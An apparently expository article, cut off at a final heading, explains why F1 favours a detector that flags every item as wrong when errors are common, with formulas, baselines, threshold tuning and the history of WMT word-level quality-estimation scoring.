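# Why a detector that flags every answer as wrong can score a high F1 when errors are common

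## What an error detector is and how F1 scores it

An error detector is a system that reads an item, such as an answer, a proof step or a citation, and labels it right or wrong. Many current detectors are large language models prompted to check work, and researchers also call them verifiers, judges or critics. Conferences use them to screen reference lists, and benchmark builders use them to find bad questions. To compare detectors, researchers run them on a test set whose errors are already known and summarize the results in a single number, very often F1, a score that comes from research on document search. If most items in the test set are wrong, a detector that flags every item without reading any can get a higher F1 than a detector that checks each one.

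### One faulty solution and four possible outcomes

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems, and asked experts to mark the earliest faulty step in each. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, since cosine repeats every 360°. The next step replaces cos 208° (about −0.88) with cos 28° (about +0.88), using the rule that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). That rule is false because the two values have opposite signs. The correct n is 152.

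A detector either flags a solution as wrong or passes it. If the solution is wrong, flagging it is a true positive and passing it is a false negative. If the solution is correct, flagging it is a false positive and passing it is a true negative. The positive class is the label whose precision and recall a score measures, and in error detection that label is usually "wrong".

Suppose a test has 100 answers, 80 of them wrong, and a careful detector flags 48 of the wrong answers and 1 of the 20 right ones.

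| | Really wrong (80) | Really right (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (49) | 48 true positives | 1 false positive |
| Passed (51) | 32 false negatives | 19 true negatives |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 48/80, or 0.60. Some papers call it the detection rate, and in medicine it is called sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of right answers that the detector flags, 1/20, or 0.05. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, or 0.95. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 48/49, or 0.98. So this detector misses 40% of the errors, but its flags are nearly always correct.

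F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. In terms of the counts, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 96 / (96 + 1 + 32) = 0.74.

The bottom of that fraction is simply the number of answers the detector flagged (49) plus the number that are really wrong (80).

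### Why F1 replaced accuracy

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of items that the detector labels correctly, but it works badly when errors are rare. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied 348 pairs of sentences from BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark that labels one sentence in each pair as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs (5.5%) no more than half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable. A detector that approved every label would be right on 329 of the 348 pairs, an accuracy of 94.5%, but would find none of the 19 doubtful labels. Its F1 would be 0 because it would have no true positives.

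A checker can agree with most labels and still miss most of the bad ones. When Tang and Qu asked the model Gemini 3.8 Flash to pick the better sentence in each pair, it agreed with the human majority on 95.3% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single human judge. But it found only 9% of the doubtful labels, while the single judge found 47%. The judge also had the higher F1, at 0.239 compared with 0.148 for the model. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 19 doubtful labels, but F1 gives the more useful ranking for someone who wants to find bad labels.

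Document search has the same problem in a more extreme form. Almost every document in a large collection is irrelevant to any given query, so a search engine that returns nothing is right about nearly all of them. In the *Evaluation* chapter of *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen (1979) proposed a measure called E that compares only two sets, the relevant documents and the retrieved ones. E is the number of documents that belong to just one of the sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. F1 is 1 minus E. According to *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), the name dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, and the letter F was apparently chosen by mistaking a different function in van Rijsbergen's book for this one. The score then spread to text classification, computer vision and medicine, often only because others in the field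 were using it.

One practical argument for using the harmonic mean in F1 is that it stops a search engine from scoring well by returning everything. Returning the whole collection guarantees a recall of 1, so a plain average of precision and recall would always be at least 0.5. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.0002. F1 therefore penalizes the flag-everything strategy heavily in search, the field it came from, but only because relevant documents there are rare.

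### What F1 leaves out

The F1 calculation leaves out the 19 right answers that the careful detector passed. This is deliberate for document search. As Christen and colleagues explain, the number of irrelevant documents can be arbitrarily large or even unknown, and adding a million more that no engine would return should not change any engine's score. Van Rijsbergen considered the false positive rate, under the name "fallout", but found it hard to justify as a replacement for precision. Nearly all documents in a large system are irrelevant, so dividing by their number is much like dividing by the size of the collection, which is the same for every engine.

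Neither argument applies to a test with 20 right answers in it. If the numbers of wrong answers caught and missed stay the same, F1 is the same whether a detector falsely flags one of 20 right answers or one of 2,000, although these are very different results. Christen and colleagues illustrate this problem with classifiers tested on 300 positive and 700 negative items. One labels 600 of the negatives correctly and another 688, but both have an F1 of 0.769 because the first offsets its 100 false alarms by catching more positives (250 against 195, working back from the published figures). They conclude that F1 suits only problems in which the negative class is of no interest.

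Error detection is rarely such a problem, because somebody has to look at the flagged items. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated citations. It argues that every flag still needs human review, so the false positive rate decides whether a conference can use a tool.

### The puzzle

Suppose a detector flags all 100 answers as wrong. It catches all 80 wrong answers but also flags the 20 right ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.80. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, which is higher than the careful detector's 0.74.

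If the careful detector also flagged the 51 answers it passed, it would catch 32 more wrong answers and raise 19 more false alarms. Each wrong answer caught adds 2 to the numerator of F1, which would rise from 96 to 160. Each new flag adds 1 to the denominator, which would rise from 129 to 180. The false alarms lower the score, but there are too few of them to outweigh the gain, so F1 would rise from about 0.74 to 0.89. Using accuracy instead wouldn't help, since flagging everything is right on 80 answers and the careful detector is right on 67.

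The same reversal appears in published results. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested tools that look for flaws in multiple-choice questions, and reported the scores of trivial detectors for comparison. One flaw was that the question already appeared online, as 54% of the test questions did. The best tool for finding these, a Google search with GPT-5 judging the results, had an F1 of 0.68, while flagging every question scored 0.70. The tool's precision was 0.86, which implies a recall of about 0.56. Like the careful detector above, it was usually right when it flagged a question but missed many that had the flaw. On a separate set of student exams, where only about 8% of the labels marked a flaw, flagging everything scored 0.14.

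Some models do flag every answer as wrong. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of checking financial statements, seven of fourteen complete model runs flagged every item. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clinical notes, some with an inserted error, and asked whether each note contained one. Across 60 combinations of model and dataset, the share of notes that a model flagged correlated strongly with its F1 (r = 0.85). On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 flagged 94% or 95% of the notes. They were also the worst at telling a faulty note from its corrected version, labelling both correctly in under 6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tossing.

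Zhang and Beheshti point out, however, that over-flagging can do little to raise the F1 of a detector that is right about 90% of the time on notes both with and without errors. It can raise F1 more for mediocre or cautious detectors, including many that researchers have tested on hard material.

### Why some test sets contain so many errors

The share of items in a test set that are really wrong is the base rate, written p. In the worked example it is 0.80. Van Rijsbergen called the corresponding quantity in document search "generality", and gave the formula that ties it to the other rates. With r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

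precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

For the careful detector, this gives a precision of 0.48/0.49, or 0.98, as before. If 5% of the answers in the test set were wrong and r and f stayed the same, the detector's precision would be 0.03/0.0775, or 0.39, and its F1 would drop from 0.74 to 0.47. The scores would drop because there would be many more right answers to flag by mistake, not because the detector would be any worse. This is why Kim and colleagues base their comparison on recall and the false positive rate, which do not depend on the base rate.

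Base rates vary widely, mostly because of how people build test sets. Experts' time is expensive, and three errors are too few to evaluate a detector well, so builders look for material that contains many. Some choose hard tasks. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses three tasks designed to make language models err, since grade-school mathematics no longer produced enough mistakes. The base rate also depends on which model writes the answers. On those three tasks, about 62% of GPT-4's responses contained an error, compared with about 80% for the weaker Llama 2 70B.

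Other builders insert the errors themselves. The clinical test sets pair each altered note with a clean version, so the base rate of errors is near one half. It is 64% in the Japanese set, which has 190 faulty notes and 105 clean ones. Kim and colleagues made most of their faulty citations by altering real ones or prompting a model to invent them, and their two public test splits contain 54.2% and 62.5% faulty entries. Faulty citations are much rarer outside the benchmark. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or about 1%. The share of citations that were fabricated is presumably far smaller, since each paper cites many works.

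Zheng and colleagues tried to balance their benchmark by selecting equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but their experts then found faulty steps in many of the solutions with right answers. The proportion was 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-style problems. As a result, the share of all solutions that are faulty rises with difficulty across the benchmark's four parts, from 207 of 400 (52%) through 594 of 1,000 and 661 of 1,000 to 759 of 1,000 (76%). A detector that flags every solution would get a higher ordinary F1 on the hardest part than on the easiest, so F1 scores on the two parts are not directly comparable.

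### Two scores that count the right answers

In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found that papers give mostly weak or indirect reasons for their choice of score. Two alternatives to F1 recur in work on error detection. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity. It is 0.78 for the careful detector and 0.50 for the one that flags everything. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's labels and the true labels, computed from all four counts in the table. It is 0.44 for the careful detector and, by convention, 0 for the one that flags everything.

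## How the F1 of flagging everything depends on the error rate

A detector's F1 depends on its recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate p of the test set. To get the formula, count each outcome as a share of all items. A share p of the items is wrong and the detector flags a share r of those, so true positives make up pr of the test set and missed errors make up p(1 − r). The remaining 1 − p of the items are right and the detector flags a share f of them, so false positives make up (1 − p)f. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

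F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f).

For the careful detector, with r = 0.6, f = 0.05 and p = 0.8, this is 0.96/1.29, or 0.74, as before.

Dividing the top and bottom by p makes the role of the base rate easier to see:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − p)/p).

The base rate now appears only as a weight on the false positive rate, f. If 10% of answers are wrong, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the weight is 9. At 50% errors the weight is 1, and at 80% it is 1/4. False alarms therefore lower a detector's F1 less as errors become more common.

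*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) derives an equivalent formula and tests the part that concerns precision. Williams measured a simple classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative items, then used the formula to predict its precision on a set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the measured precision. Such predictions work only if r and f stay the same when the base rate changes. They did in Williams's artificial data, but may not across two benchmarks whose errors differ in difficulty.

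### Detectors that ignore the item

Flagging everything means that r = 1 and f = 1, so the formula reduces to

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

A detector could also flag each item at random with some fixed probability q. It would flag about a share q of the wrong items and the same share of the right ones, so r and f would both be about q, and

F1 ≈ 2pq / (p + q).

This formula is approximate because F1 is a ratio, and the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. But the approximation is close. If a detector flags each of 100 items by coin toss and half the items are wrong, the formula gives 0.500 and the true average F1 is about 0.499.

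The more items random flagging flags, the higher its F1 on average, so it scores highest when it flags everything. Each extra flag adds 1 to the denominator of F1. An item picked at random is wrong with probability p, so the flag also adds 2p to the numerator on average. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it whenever the ratio of the two additions is greater than the fraction itself. That ratio is 2p here, and the F1 of random flagging is 2p multiplied by q/(p + q), where q is the fraction of items flagged. This is always less than 2p, so another flag always raises F1 on average.

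The table below gives the F1 of three detectors that ignore their input, calculated from these formulas.

| Base rate p | Flag everything | Flag half at random | Flag a share p at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

A detector that knows the error rate p and flags that share of items at random has an F1 of only p. Flagging everything beats it by p(1 − p)/(1 + p), a gap that peaks at about 0.17 when 41% of items are wrong. A coin toss is a much weaker baseline at high error rates. Balepur and colleagues compared their tools for finding flawed exam questions with a coin toss, flagging everything and flagging nothing. For questions that already appeared online, the formula gives a coin toss an F1 of about 0.52. Compared only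 with that, the best tool would have looked like a clear success, but it scored lower than flagging everything.

The last row of the table matches an example in *Ten quick tips for machine learning in computational biology* (Chicco, 2017), in which a faulty classifier labels all 100 test items positive. Because 95 of them are positive, its F1 is 97.44%, and a researcher who looked only at that number would think the classifier was excellent. We can also check a published score by solving the formula for the base rate. An F1 of F is better than flagging everything only if the base rate of errors is below F/(2 − F), which is 67% for an F1 of 0.8 and 82% for 0.9.

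A high baseline also leaves little room for good detectors to score higher. When 80% of answers are wrong, flagging everything scores 0.89, so all better detectors score between 0.89 and 1. This matters when a benchmark averages F1 over parts with different error rates. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) considers a classifier that assigns two labels, one that applies to 50% of items and one that applies to 10%. Assigning both labels to every item gives an average F1 of 0.42. Detecting the common label perfectly would raise the average to 0.59, while detecting the rare one perfectly would raise it to more than 0.8. The average therefore gives much more credit for progress on the rare label, even though it seems to weight the labels equally.

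### The Dutch Draw

*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a baseline, usable with any score, for how well a detector can do while ignoring its input. A Dutch Draw classifier flags a fixed number of items, chosen at random, and the baseline is the best average score that any such classifier can get, whatever number it flags. Fixing the number of flags also fixes the denominator of F1, so only the true positives vary and the formula 2pq/(p + q) gives the average F1 exactly. This average rises with q, the share of items flagged, so no Dutch Draw classifier has a higher average F1 than the one that flags everything. For accuracy, the best Dutch Draw classifier gives every item the more common label.

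There are other ways to ignore the input, such as flagging every third item or always flagging the first 50. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, proved that none of them achieves a higher F1 on average than flagging everything. Because a fixed list of answers might happen to match the true labels perfectly, they assume that the test set is shuffled. They also consider only scores that do not depend on the order of the items, which include F1 and almost every other common score. After shuffling, a detector's expected score depends only on how many items it flags. It is an average of the scores for flagging no items, one item, two items and so on, weighted by how often the detector flags each number. An average can't exceed its largest component, which for F1 is the score for flagging everything.

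Flagging everything to get the best trivial F1 also requires no information about the test set, whereas the best trivial strategy for accuracy depends on whether more than half of the items are wrong.

### F-beta has the same problem

Researchers who care more about precision or more about recall sometimes use F-beta, a weighted version of F1. A parameter β sets the weight, with values above 1 favoring recall and values below 1 favoring precision. In terms of the same three rates,

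F-beta = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + pr + (1 − p)f).

If a fraction p of answers are wrong, flagging everything gives an Fβ score of (1 + β²)p / (1 + β²p). At 80% errors, this is 0.95 for β = 2, which favors recall, and 0.83 for β = 0.5, which favors precision. As β shrinks, the score falls towards p but never below it. Flagging a random fraction q of answers scores (1 + β²)pq / (β²p + q). Flach and Kull (2015) point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that this score rises with q for every β. They conclude that the baseline to beat is a classifier that labels everything positive, whichever β a researcher uses.

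### What a real detector has to do to win

A detector beats flagging everything when

2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f) > 2p / (1 + p).

Dividing both sides by 2p and multiplying out gives r(1 + p) > p + pr + (1 − p)f. The term pr cancels, which leaves

r > p + (1 − p)f.

To beat the F1 of flagging every answer, even a detector with no false alarms must catch more than a fraction p of the errors, where p is the fraction of answers that are wrong. If 80% of answers are wrong, a detector that catches 75% of the errors and never flags a right answer has a lower F1 than one that flags everything. False alarms increase the required recall. At the same error rate, a false positive rate of 0.05 raises it from 0.80 to 0.81, and a rate of 0.7 raises it to 0.94.

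Flach and Kull give a quick test based on the same comparison. Any model whose precision or recall is below the base rate has a lower F1 than flagging everything. A model can pass this test and still have a lower F1. With 50% errors, a detector with recall r = 0.6 and f = 0.3 has a precision of 0.67, so both its precision and recall are above the base rate. But its F1 is 0.63, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything, and it would need a recall of 0.65 to match that at the same f.

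A detector differs from flagging everything only in the answers it passes, so the condition can also be stated in terms of those answers. The detector has the higher F1 only if it misses fewer errors than p times the number of right answers it passes. In the example with 80 wrong answers out of 100, the careful detector passes 19 right answers, so it could miss at most 15 errors, but it misses 32. Equivalently, the share of passed answers that are wrong must be below p/(1 + p), which is 44% at this base rate. The careful detector's share is 63%, which is lower than the 80% in the whole test set, so it is sorting the answers usefully, but not well enough to beat flagging everything on F1.

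Many useful detectors have a lower F1 than flagging everything. Researchers often plot recall against the false positive rate, in what is called ROC space. Detectors that ignore their input lie on average along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and better ones lie above it. Points with the same F1 form a straight line whose slope depends on the error rate, p. *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) maps this pattern and several others like it. The line for flagging everything runs from a recall of p at the left edge to the top right corner. The triangle between this line and the diagonal covers a share p of the area above the diagonal. So at 80% errors, four-fifths of the region that is better than chance has a lower F1 than flagging everything. Real detectors aren't spread evenly over that region, so the share of them that score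 lower may not be four-fifths.

Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard models to predict heart disease, and two of them scored in this gap. In the test set, 58% of patients had heart disease, so flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.735. Three models beat that, but a decision tree scored 0.727 and k-nearest neighbors, which labels each patient by looking at similar ones, scored 0.710. The researchers call scoring below flagging everyone a major warning sign and say that the decision tree should not be used.

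That may be too harsh a verdict on what the models had learned. The published scores imply that k-nearest neighbors found 11 of 18 patients with heart disease and wrongly flagged 2 of 13 without it. Its recall was 0.61, below the 0.65 required by the condition above. Finding one more patient would have raised its F1 to 0.75, above the baseline. Its accuracy was 0.71, well above the 0.58 from flagging everyone. The test set is too small to say much about either model, but a model can score an F1 below the baseline because it flags too few items, even if it has learned something.

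The baseline can be hard to beat even when positives are fairly rare. In another test, van de Bijl and colleagues adapted six image models to recognize 40 facial attributes in about 20,000 photographs. All six models scored below the baseline on five of the attributes, including whether the person wore a necklace. For that attribute, flagging every photograph gave an F1 of 0.242, which implies a base rate of about 14%, and the best model scored 0.109.

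### Three detectors at three error rates

The next table compares the careful detector with an over-flagging one, which catches 95% of errors but also flags 70% of correct answers. The scores come from the general formula, with r and f held constant across base rates.

| Detector | r | f | F1 at p = 0.1 | F1 at p = 0.5 | F1 at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
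| Over-flagging | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Flag everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

When 10% of answers are wrong, the careful detector has a far higher F1 than the over-flagging detector. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, while the over-flagging detector flags 95 wrong ones and 630 right ones. At 50% errors, their F1 scores are almost equal. At 80%, the careful detector's F1 is the lowest by a wide margin, although it still flags the same percentage of wrong answers and the same percentage of right ones.

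The careful detector's F1 barely rises as the error rate goes from 50% to 80% because it is already close to its maximum. Precision can't exceed 1, so F1 can't exceed 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall. That maximum is 0.75 for the careful detector, which has a recall of 0.6, and 0.97 for the over-flagging detector. When nearly every answer is wrong, almost any detector has high precision, so F1 depends mostly on recall.

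At 80% errors, the over-flagging detector has an F1 of 0.894, slightly higher than the 0.889 from flagging everything. Out of 100 answers it passes ten, of which four (40%) are wrong, just under the 44% limit. Solving the condition for p shows that a detector scores lower than flagging everything when the error rate is above (r − f)/(1 − f). This threshold is 58% for the careful detector and 83% for the over-flagging one.

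### Where F1 puts the threshold

So far r and f have been fixed, but developers can often change them. Many detectors estimate the probability that an item is wrong and flag it if that probability is above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Lipton and colleagues showed that if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3 are wrong, and so on, the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the detector can achieve.

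The reason is the same as for random flagging. Flagging an item that has a probability s of being wrong adds 2s to the numerator of F1 on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, that is, if s is greater than half of it. A developer can therefore start with the item most likely to be wrong and keep flagging down the list until the probability falls to half the F1 reached so far. For F-beta, the threshold is F-beta/(1 + β²). Lipton and colleagues also proved a version for detectors whose scores are not probabilities, and they acknowledge that another group had recently derived a result similar to the half-F1 rule. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) describes how later theorists extended such results to a broad family of metrics.

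The best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, and since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. Maximizing accuracy always calls for a threshold of 0.5, so maximizing F1 means flagging at least as many items, and usually more. The threshold also depends on the other items in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if it is the most suspicious one in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the same item is not flagged.

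A calibrated detector that has learned nothing about individual items gives every item the same probability of being wrong, p. Its flags are therefore no better than random, and the F1 of random flagging is always below 2p. The threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it is below p, and the detector should flag every item. This is the second result that Lipton and colleagues proved, and it holds at any base rate above zero. With 2% errors, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.039 and a threshold of 0.0196, just below the 0.02 that the detector assigns to each item.

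Even a detector that has learned something about which answers are wrong can get its highest F1 by flagging everything. Suppose 160 of 200 answers are wrong. A calibrated detector gives 150 answers a 90% chance of being wrong and the other 50 a 50% chance, so 135 of the first group and 25 of the second are wrong. Flagging only the first group gives an F1 of 270/310, or 0.87, while flagging everything gives 320/360, or 0.89. The F1-optimal setting therefore ignores the detector's finding that answers in the second group are far more likely to be right. At this base rate, passing an answer improves F1 only if its chance of being wrong is below 44%.

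### What happens to detectors tuned for F1

Lipton and colleagues saw a version of this in practice when they built a system to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. They tuned it for macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual terms. For "Humans", a common term that the system recognized well, the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. The system had almost no information for recognizing "Platypus". The best F1 for that term was below 0.0005, the threshold was half of that, and "Platypus" became one of several very rare terms that the system assigned to more than a third of all test documents. Good scores on other terms hid this problem, but nobody would use a tagger that did this for its only term.

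The effect is milder for a classifier that has some real information. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used a classifier to find mentions of 19 values, such as security or achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. With the default threshold of 0.5, it found 39% fewer mentions than the expert annotators had marked. Tuning the threshold for macro-F1 overcorrected this, and the classifier found 28% too many. When Yeste and Rosso instead set the thresholds so that the classifier would label each value as often as the annotators did, the total was within 1% of the correct number, and macro-F1 was the same as when they tuned for it.

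When positives are very rare, tuning for F1 can also produce a detector that flags almost nothing. Developers usually choose a threshold by trying many on a limited sample, and a very high one can score best by luck if the few items it flags happen to be positive. Lipton and colleagues simulated this with a classifier that had learned nothing. As the base rate fell, the chosen threshold shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, even with a million items to tune on. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification with unbalanced classes, similarly notes that relabeling a single positive item can move the best threshold to one of the two extremes. Lipton and colleagues estimate that the problem persists until the sample has about (1 − p)/p² items, where p is the base rate. That is 2,450 items at a base rate of 2%, but only 2 at 50%. When half the answers in a test set are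 wrong, an uninformative detector tuned for F1 will therefore almost certainly flag nearly everything.

Many language models used as error detectors give only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. But a developer can try several prompts and keep the one with the highest F1. If one prompt made a model behave like the careful detector in the table and another made it over-flag, the developer would keep the careful prompt on a test set with 10% errors and the over-flagging prompt on one with 80%. On the second test set, the over-flagging prompt would flag 70% of right answers, and its F1 would be only 0.005 higher than that of a detector that flags every answer.

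## Machine translation: a shared task that dropped F1 on the "bad" label

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem in 2014 and changed their official score two years later. It came up in a shared task at WMT, a yearly workshop that is now a conference. In a shared task, the organizers release a test set, research teams submit their systems' output, and the organizers rank the results. The task was quality estimation, which means judging a machine translation without a correct translation to compare it with.

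In the word-level version, a system acts as an error detector by labeling each translated word OK or BAD, where BAD means the word needs editing. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" "I" and "Spanish" are BAD, and the other words are OK. Translation software could highlight the BAD words for a human translator to fix.

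### The 2014 results

In *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) ranked systems by F1 on the BAD label because the aim was to find wrong words. They acknowledged that this score ignores how many OK words a system labels correctly, so they also reported MCC and accuracy. For comparison, they scored two baselines, one that labels every word OK and one that labels every word BAD.

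| Language pair | Words that were BAD | F1 of all-BAD | F1 of best system | Its recall | Its false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 35.6% | 0.525 | 0.487 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Spanish–English | 17.6% | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| English–German | 28.7% | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| German–English | 22.4% | 0.366 | 0.261 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published F1, accuracy and share of BAD words. For example, the best English–Spanish system had an accuracy of 61.62%, so its false positives and false negatives together made up 38.38% of all words. True positives must have made up 18.24% of all words for its F1 to be 0.4873. Dividing that by the 35.62% of words that were BAD gives a recall of 0.51.

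All-BAD beat every submitted system on three of the four language pairs. Bojar and colleagues called this remarkable and wrote that either the predictions were poor or "the chosen evaluation approach is misleading".

Both explanations are partly right. The English–Spanish winner flagged 39% of the words, and 46% of those were BAD, not much better than the 36% expected from flagging at random. The Spanish–English winner was far more selective. It flagged only about 6% of the words, and 55% of those were BAD, three times the share in the whole test set. It still lost to all-BAD because it found too few of the errors. Its recall was 0.199, and with its false positive rate it needed about 0.205 to match all-BAD. So a trivial detector can get a higher F1 than real detectors even when only 18% of items are wrong, if the real detectors are weak enough.

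Bojar and colleagues suspected that tuning was part of the problem, since some teams had optimized their systems for accuracy or squared error instead of F1. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the LIMSI team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on its training data, and its English–Spanish system scored 0.473, also below the score for labeling every word BAD. Five of the seven systems for that language pair were less accurate than labeling every word OK.

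### Five artificial labelings against 17 systems

The organizers kept F1 on BAD as the main score in 2015. Logacheva, Lukasik and Specia (2016), in *Metrics for Evaluation of Word-Level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, then tested it against five alternatives. They wanted a score that favors finding BAD words but doesn't reward a system for labeling nearly everything BAD. Asking translators which systems actually helped them would have been expensive, so they made five artificial labelings that a good score should rank below real systems:

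- all-BAD, which flags every word
- all-OK, which flags none
- "pessimistic", which flags 90% of words and finds 90% of the BAD ones but only 10% of the OK ones
- "optimistic", which labels 98% of words OK, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 on BAD
- random, which draws labels in the same proportions as the true ones

They compared these artificial labelings with 17 real systems from the 2015 task. The table shows how many of the real systems each score ranked below each artificial labeling.

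| Score | All-BAD | All-OK | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on BAD | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F1-multiplied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Phrase-level F1 on BAD | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Phrase-level F1-multiplied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Sequence correlation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The phrase-level scores count runs of neighboring words with the same label, and give partial credit when a system gets only some of the words in a run right. Scoring by runs made the problem much worse, even though it seems sensible given that translation errors often span several words. All-BAD outranked 16 of the 17 systems, probably because it turns each sentence into one long flagged run, which covers every faulty phrase but counts as a single flag. Sequence correlation also compares runs, and penalizes a system for producing too many or too few.

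### Why multiplying works

F1-multiplied is the F1 for BAD times the F1 for OK. The second factor treats OK as the positive class, so correctly passed words take the place of true positives:

F1-OK = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

A system that labels every word BAD never correctly labels a word OK, so its F1 on OK is 0. The product of its two F1 scores is therefore also 0, however common BAD words are. Labeling every word OK also scores 0, because the F1 on BAD is 0. Logacheva and colleagues rejected the usual alternative, an average of the two F1 scores weighted by how common each label is, because most words are OK and the F1 on OK would largely determine the average. In the 2014 Spanish–English data, labeling every word OK scored 0.744 on that average, compared with 0.795 for the best system.

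Specia, Logacheva and Scarton (2016), in *5th Quality Estimation Shared Task*, rescored the 2015 results with the new measure. A system called QuEst++-PA had an F1 on BAD of 0.343, just above the 0.318 for labelling every word BAD, but its F1 on OK was only 0.244. These figures imply that it flagged about 88% of the words in a test set where 19% were BAD. The product of its two scores is 0.084 (the slides print 0.836, evidently an error), the lowest of the 17 systems, whereas F1 on BAD had placed it above four of them.

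But F1-multiplied gives no such protection against random flagging. If a share p of words is BAD and a detector flags a share p at random, each F1 is about equal to the share of words with that label, so the product is about p(1 − p). For the 2015 data that is 0.15, and flagging 38% of words at random would raise it to about 0.18. The organizers' baseline, a simple statistical model, scored 0.147, lower than random flagging, even though it identified BAD words better than chance. It flagged only about 5% of the words, but by a similar calculation about 43% of those were BAD.

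### The case against MCC

Logacheva and colleagues considered MCC too "optimistic", because it ranked the labeling of that name above 15 of the 17 systems. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Their paper prints a plus sign in the numerator, which would prevent the score from ever being negative. A detector that labels everything BAD has no true negatives (TN) or false negatives (FN), so the numerator is 0.

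Unlike the other four labelings (all-BAD, all-OK, pessimistic and random), the optimistic labeling contains information about which words are wrong. Nine out of ten words it flags are BAD, compared with 19% of all words in the test set, and no detector could manage that by guessing. Its MCC works out to about 0.27. The two highest-scoring real systems also come to about 0.27, but they flagged more than a third of all words.

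The strength of the objection to MCC therefore depends on how the labels will be used. A translator who wants to catch most errors has little use for a tool that finds one error in ten, and Logacheva and colleagues explicitly wanted a score that favors recall. But someone who wants only a few reliable warnings might prefer the optimistic labeling to any of the real systems.

They also measured how often each score found a statistically significant difference between two systems. F1-multiplied did so for 81% of pairs, F1 on BAD for 79% and MCC for 63%. Phrase-level F1 on BAD had the highest rate, 86%, but it also ranked all-BAD above 16 real systems, so a score that separates systems clearly doesn't necessarily rank them sensibly.

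### The repeated-sampling test

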